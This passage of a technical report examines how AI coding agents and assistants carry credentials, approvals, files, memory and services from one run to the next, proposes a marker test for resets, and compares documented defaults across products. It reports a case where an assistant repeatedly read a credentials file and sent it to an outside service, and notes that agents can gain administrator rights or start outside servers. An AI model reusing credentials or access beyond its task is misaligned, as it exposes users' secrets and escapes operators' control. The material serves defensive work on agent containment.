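An operator can test whether a reset works by planting harmless markers in each channel and looking for them from a new run. Each marker needs a random name that couldn't appear by chance.

| Channel | Harmless marker | Check from the new run |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and accounts | A key to an empty test account | Search for copies, then try the key |
| Permissions | Access to an empty folder | Try to open the folder |
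| Files and processes | A text file in every writable folder, and a process that does nothing | Search the disk and list the processes |
| Cloud resources | An empty storage area with a tag | List the account's resources, then try the address directly |
| Memory | A note containing a made-up word | Make a related request and inspect what the harness loads |
| Shared services | A small file, and a request for a package that doesn't exist | Search the service's files, folders and visible logs |

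The test has six steps:

1. Plant the markers from an ordinary run, using the agent's own tools and permissions.
2. Search for them before the reset. If the search misses a marker that is certainly there, the search needs fixing.
3. End the run and carry out the normal reset.
4. Start a new run and search with the access that an ordinary run has.
5. Search again as an administrator, from outside the sandbox.
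6. Remove every marker that is left.

After the reset, the new run and the administrator each search for the marker. If the new run finds it and can use it, the channel is open. If only the administrator finds it, the reset didn't erase the marker but the new run couldn't reach it, so a later change to the network or permissions could open the channel.

The tester should repeat this with runs that crash, time out or run out of steps, because clean-up often differs in those cases, as it does with Lambda's temporary files after a crash. The tester also needs to record which machine each run used. If a service sometimes reuses machines, finding no marker on a fresh machine doesn't show that the service clears used ones.

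### What a negative result leaves untested

Finding nothing in a few tests is weak evidence about rare failures. If a marker never reappears in n independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Thirty clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Three hundred clean tests lower that limit to about 1%, which still allows about two failures a day in a system that does 200 runs a day.

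The test covers only the places where somebody put a marker, so it gives no information about the clipboard or a build cache if the tester didn't think of them. An agent may also search more thoroughly than the test does, or gain administrator rights and write to places that an ordinary run can't reach. The operator could plant some markers with administrator rights to test those places.

Some leftovers take time to appear. A job scheduled for the first of the month won't show up in a list of running processes on the tenth. Ding and colleagues note that a poisoned memory can become active long after the session that created it. Searching for one made-up word a minute after the reset wouldn't reveal this. Testing again a day and a month later would catch some of these cases.

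A marker also can't reveal contamination that predates the test. If an agent saved a key in the snapshot last month, a marker placed today will disappear when the machine reverts, but the key will be restored. To find the key, the operator has to inspect the snapshot itself or compare it with an image built from scratch.

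## Which channels deployed agents leave open

People who use a commercial agent usually get whatever reset the product comes with, along with its settings for logins, saved approvals and memory. Companies document how they intend these settings to work, but only a test, such as the one with markers, can confirm that the product behaves as described.

### One repair and its leftovers

Suppose somebody asks an agent to fix the script that produces the nightly sales report. The agent installs a missing package, starts a test database and reads the database password from a configuration file. It gets approval to run the test command and discovers that the tests fail unless the database starts first. Then it corrects the script.

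The user asked only for the corrected script, but the repair may also leave behind the package, the running database, a copy of the password, the approval and a note about the tests. What the next run inherits depends on where the agent worked. The five common settings are a disposable cloud sandbox, a developer's own computer, an always-on personal assistant, an agent a company has built for its own work, and a cluster for training or testing models.

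### A new machine for every session

In the web version of Claude Code, each session gets a new virtual machine and a fresh copy of the project's repository. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the operator can add a setup script that installs software before the agent starts. Anthropic saves the disk when the script finishes and starts later sessions from that copy for about seven days. The copy is made before the agent starts work, so it doesn't include the package from the repair. It also leaves out running programs, such as the test database. As with AWS's SnapStart, the copy would include any password the setup script saved, and at 200 runs a day, about 1,400 sessions would start with it.

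The user's GitHub token stays outside the machine. The agent gets a limited credential, which a proxy (a program that relays requests) exchanges for the token on the way to GitHub. Later sessions can use the same GitHub connection without holding the token. The database password has no such protection. In July 2026 these environments had no dedicated store for secrets, so the operator had to put a password in an environment variable, which anyone who uses the environment can read. By September, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, customers on the Pro and Max plans could also keep API keys outside the machine, but Team and Enterprise customers couldn't yet.

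Anthropic takes the machine back after an unspecified period of inactivity. If the user reopens the session, a new machine starts with the old conversation. The test database is gone, but if the agent printed the password during the repair, the password is still in the conversation. Deleting the session permanently removes the conversation.

In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, the operator can enter a password as a secret or as an environment variable. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that only the setup script can use a secret, because Codex removes it before the agent starts, whereas a variable stays available for the whole task. A secret works well for a password needed only to download packages. In this repair the agent needs the password for the tests, so the operator would have to use a variable, and later tasks in that environment would get it too. In a forum post, *Codex best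 practices for persistent secrets*, a developer describes a similar problem with a program that calls several language models and so needs their keys for as long as the container runs.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in a temporary environment for at most 59 minutes per session, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. It pushes its changes to a branch, a separate line of work in the repository. The repository is a shared service that has to stay open because it holds the result. If the agent copied the database password into the script, a later session that starts from that branch would get the password along with the repair.

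Copilot also has a memory feature that stores facts about a repository, such as how to run the tests, for use by several Copilot products. Each fact includes a reference to the code that supports it, and GitHub says Copilot checks that code before using the fact. The rule about starting the database first would pass if the code supports it. A server address that appears nowhere in the repository should fail, so the note that Monday's run left in the earlier memory example probably wouldn't work here. Copilot checks personal preferences less strictly, deciding for itself whether they still apply.

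GitHub also calls the cloud sandboxes for Copilot's command-line version "ephemeral", but it saves a snapshot when a user stops a session. Resuming the session restores its files, environment variables and unfinished work, so the package would return, as would a password stored in a variable. Deleting the session removes the snapshot.

These resets don't remove a server the agent has started at another company. Codex turns off the agent's internet access by default, which prevents most cases of this kind. Claude Code's default network setting allows connections to package registries, GitHub and the main cloud platforms, so an agent with a cloud key could still start a server on one of those platforms.

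### A developer's own computer

If the developer runs the agent on their own computer, the package remains installed after the repair, and the test database runs until somebody stops it or restarts the computer. Claude Code also saves a transcript of each session to disk as unencrypted text. Anthropic warns that the transcript includes everything that passes through a tool, so if the agent reads the configuration file, the transcript will contain a copy of the password.

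Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. Until then a later session can usually open them, because commands that only read files don't need approval unless the user has restricted reading outside the project. Willison (2025), a software developer who converts his logs into readable documents, calls the 30-day deletion "nasty" and shows how to extend the limit to 99,999 days.

The approval to run the tests can outlast the transcript. If the user selects "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code normally saves a rule in the repository's folder, and Anthropic says the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. The rule can also cover more than the command the user saw. In Anthropic's example, approving one test command allows every command that begins with the same words. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* also stated in May 2026 that approval to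 edit files ends with the session. In the earlier example, where the user allowed all edits to source files on Monday, Claude Code would have asked again on Thursday.

Claude Code also saves notes, and a commentator's guide, *Claude Code Memory*, says it does so by default. Each repository has its own notes, and Anthropic says every session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them. The 30-day clean-up doesn't delete the notes. The `claude purge` command deletes a project's transcripts and notes, but not the user's login or the session's temporary files. Anthropic's list of what the command deletes doesn't include saved approvals.

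NordLayer, which sells security software, has described a coding assistant that repeatedly read the same credentials. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an engineer asked the assistant to review software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to an access token in a configuration file that also contained production passwords and credentials for two other systems. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent its contents to an outside AI service each time. In a new copy of the project that lacked the file, it read all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more credentials. It later acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

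People had put the credentials in the file, so the assistant didn't inherit anything that an earlier session had gained. The case is still relevant because the file stayed in place and the project's instructions pointed to it, so later sessions could find the credentials again without any memory. The assistant's warning would have reached the next session only if somebody had saved it in a similar way. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika blames the repetition on agents not retaining rules between sessions, and a saved note to read only the access token might have prevented some of it. The account comes from a vendor describing what its own monitoring product observed, and TechRadar doesn't name the assistant or report whether anyone replaced the passwords.

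### An always-on assistant

OpenClaw-style assistants wait in a loop for messages and scheduled triggers, and each run handles one event. Pirch and colleagues divide what these agents store into persistent and ephemeral state. Persistent state includes the files that describe the agent's personality and tools, and its credentials and permissions. Ephemeral state includes the task queue, session history, tool outputs and logs. The agent doesn't need ephemeral state for its basic operation, so the operator can delete it after each event, but may not do so.

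Temporary state can also become persistent. When a conversation gets too long, the agent condenses it, and mistakes or planted text can end up in its lasting notes. Suppose the owner requests the repair by phone message, and the agent includes the database password in its notes on how to run the tests. The password stays there even if the owner clears the session history that evening.

The package and the database also stay, because the assistant's machine keeps running. The repair could change the assistant itself, since these agents can install new skills or modify their own code. If it installed a skill for repairing report scripts, that skill would be available for every later request.

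An always-on agent doesn't have to hold its own credentials, though. NemoClaw, Nvidia's version, runs the whole agent in a sandbox, makes some folders read-only and stores credentials where the agent can't directly reach them. Its owner can therefore keep the agent running without giving it a password that it could save.

### Agents that companies build

A company can build its own repair agent and run it in sandboxes hosted by OpenAI. Each session gets a separate workspace, so a new session on Tuesday doesn't contain Monday's package or test database. The company decides how to supply the password. According to OpenAI, code written by the agent can read a password supplied as an environment variable, but a vault credential keeps the real value outside the sandbox.

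The workspace lasts as long as the company's application keeps the session going. A connected sandbox receives regular keep-alive signals, even between requests, and OpenAI can delete it after an hour without activity or signals. If the application opens one session and sends it a new task every night, Monday's files could still be there on Tuesday. Opening a new session for each task and deleting it afterwards avoids this. OpenAI also publishes a separate copy of anything in the outputs folder. The application can download that copy after the sandbox is gone, including any repair log saved there with the password in it.

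Outbound internet access is on by default in these sandboxes, unlike in the cloud version of Codex. Unless the company restricts this access, the agent may be able to open accounts or start servers elsewhere.

Other providers use the word "session" differently. In Cloudflare's sandboxes, several sessions share the same files, and deleting one session leaves the sandbox running. A company that started a new session for each task in the same sandbox would still pass files from one task to the next. Cloudflare recommends separate sandboxes to keep different users' data apart.

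A company may give an agent a clean sandbox but still leave credentials within its reach. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of work by Nvidia's security testers, who examined agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. They found tokens in code repositories, configuration files, command histories and environment variables. Some agents held individual users' credentials but were open to any authorized user of the internal network. Nvidia recommends short-lived tokens for each task. It says only that it assessed "multiple" agents, so its findings don't show how common these problems are.

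### Training and test clusters

A developer training a model might run the same repair in thousands of containers. What remains afterwards depends mainly on which services those containers share. Developers build these clusters for their own use, so they publish no default settings to compare with those of commercial products. OpenAI's report on its 2026 incident describes only its own cluster and isn't evidence of how other developers set up theirs.

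### Documented lifetimes and defaults

The dates below are those of the documentation, all from 2026.

| Product | Item | Documented lifetime | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web | Machine | Until an unspecified period of inactivity | Anthropic, September 20 |
| Claude Code on the web | Disk copy made after setup | About seven days | Anthropic, July 28 |
| Codex cloud | Container saved after setup | Up to 12 hours | OpenAI, June 3 |
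| Codex cloud | Secrets | Until the agent starts | OpenAI, June 3 |
| Copilot cloud agent | Session | At most 59 minutes | GitHub, June 23 |
| Copilot cloud sandbox | Snapshot of a stopped session | Until somebody deletes the session | GitHub, June 24 |
| Copilot Memory | Unused fact or preference | 28 days | GitHub, June 26 |
| Claude Code on a computer | Transcript | 30 days by default | Anthropic, October 16 |
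| Claude Code on a computer | Login file, notes and background-session records | Until the user deletes them | Anthropic, October 16 |
| Claude Code on a computer | "Don't ask again" for a shell command | Until somebody removes the rule | Anthropic, October 31 |
| Claude Code on a computer | Approval to edit files | Until the session ends | Anthropic, October 31 |
| OpenAI-hosted sandbox | Workspace | At least an hour after activity and signals stop | OpenAI, October 26 |

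These figures show how long a product keeps an item. A password or login may stop working sooner or later than that.

In the next table, "open by default" means a later run normally gets what an earlier one left. "Configurable" means whether it does depends on a choice the user or operator makes. "Not documented" means the descriptions above don't give enough information to tell.

| Arrangement | Credentials | Remembered approvals | Files and processes | Memory | Shared services |
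|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Configurable | Not documented | Closed by default | Not documented | Configurable |
| Claude Code on the web | Closed by default | Not documented | Closed by default | Not documented | Configurable |
| Copilot cloud agent, individual plan | Not documented | Not documented | Closed by default | Open by default | Open by default |
| Claude Code on a computer | Open by default | Configurable | Open by default | Open by default | Configurable |
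| OpenClaw-style assistant | Open by default | Open by default | Open by default | Open by default | Not documented |
| OpenAI-hosted sandbox | Configurable | Not documented | Closed by default | Not documented | Configurable |
| Training or test cluster | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

The coding agents' shared service is the repository. Copilot pushes its work there automatically, while the other products leave more of that decision to the user. The OpenClaw entries come from research by Pirch and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues, not from the developer's documentation. The table has no column for servers and accounts at outside companies because every entry would be "not documented".

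Some of the "closed" entries apply only on the provider's machines. A customer can run Claude Code's web sessions on its own infrastructure, but then must isolate them and supply the Git credentials itself. Copilot's cloud agent can also run on an organization's own machines, according to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*. If the organization reuses a machine without wiping it between jobs, files can pass from one job to the next.

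### Why operators keep channels open

One reason is that preparing a new machine takes time. In another forum post, *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a developer reports that setup for one project often takes 13 minutes or longer, so a change of a few lines takes 15 minutes. At 200 runs a day, 13 minutes of setup per run takes more than 43 hours of machine time. Keeping a machine on avoids this delay, but an image prepared in advance can also avoid much of it. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent starts 20% faster with Actions custom images* (2026) describes such an image and mentions an earlier 50% improvement. If both figures are reductions in the same waiting time, the agent now takes about 40% as long to start as it did before both changes.

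Unfinished work is a stronger reason. Sessions of Copilot's cloud agent can't run longer than 59 minutes, and GitHub advises users to break longer tasks into smaller ones. This works for code, because each session can continue from the previous session's branch, but less well for a large calculation whose intermediate results exist only in the machine's memory.

Coder (2026), which sells development environments, notes that OpenAI is buying Ona, whose technology will help Codex handle work lasting hours or days. Coder wants customers to be able to run Codex on their own infrastructure. It argues that one container per repository doesn't match how developers work, and that regulated companies can't send code and secrets to an outside cloud. These constraints are real, but Coder would profit from the change. Customers who host the agent themselves also become responsible for cleaning up after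 it.

GitHub promotes resumable sandboxes as a way for users to continue work on another device without copying files or reinstalling software. Keeping old sessions is also inexpensive. A snapshot costs $0.005 per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) per month, or five cents a month for 10 gibibytes. A running session with four gibibytes of memory costs about 13 cents an hour, or $93 over 30 days. Users therefore have a good financial reason to stop a session but almost none to delete it, even if the snapshot contains a working password.

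Scheduled tasks may run when nobody is available to log in, such as at 2 a.m., so the operator must either leave a login or key in place or use a broker that supplies a token when the job starts. Repeated logins are also inconvenient when someone is available. aibox, a small open-source project, keeps Codex's login in a folder outside the container, so the user has to sign in only once, even after rebuilding the container (aibox, *OpenAI Codex CLI*).

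With memory, users don't have to explain the same things again. GitHub (2026) wants Copilot to build knowledge that grows with every use instead of starting from scratch in each session. In March 2026, GitHub turned memory on by default for individual subscribers, who previously had to opt in (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, GitHub, 2026). For organizations, memory stays off until an administrator enables it.

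GitHub deletes an agent's notes after 28 days, but successful use can restart the count, so a note that the agent checks and uses every night could last as long as the job does. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking the agent to forget a note only lowers the note's rating, and the user has to delete it in GitHub's settings.

### Keeping the work without keeping the machine

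Most of these reasons justify keeping particular items, and few of them require keeping the whole machine.

| Reason | What has to last | What the operator can still remove |
|---|---|---|
| Faster start | An image built before any agent ran | The machine after every run |
| Resuming a code change | The branch and perhaps the conversation | Installed packages, processes and variables |
| Resuming a long calculation | Saved intermediate results, or the machine if saving them isn't practical | Credentials, during the pause |
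| Running on a schedule | The schedule and a way to get a new token | The token after every run |
| Remembering preferences | Notes that the user can read and delete | Passwords and server addresses |

A branch is also easier to review than a snapshot. A reviewer can read the changed lines in a branch and may notice a password, while a snapshot can contain thousands of files that nobody chose to save. The saved conversation needs review too, because it can bring a password into an otherwise clean machine.

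With disposable machines, somebody has to maintain the image they start from, and an agent that loses its installed tools may spend part of each run restoring them. Keeping the machine may be sensible if the agent handles only public data and has no credentials, since a later run would inherit little more than software.

Disposable machines suit an always-on assistant less well, because its owner wants it to have lasting access to email, calendars and other accounts. Replacing its machine every night would help only a little if the new one received the same logins. The owner can get more protection by keeping the keys out of the assistant's reach, as NemoClaw does, and by limiting what the assistant can do with each account.

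For the sales-report repair, the operator could keep the branch and the note about starting the database, then delete the machine. If the agent had its own temporary database password, the operator could also cancel that password when the tests finished.
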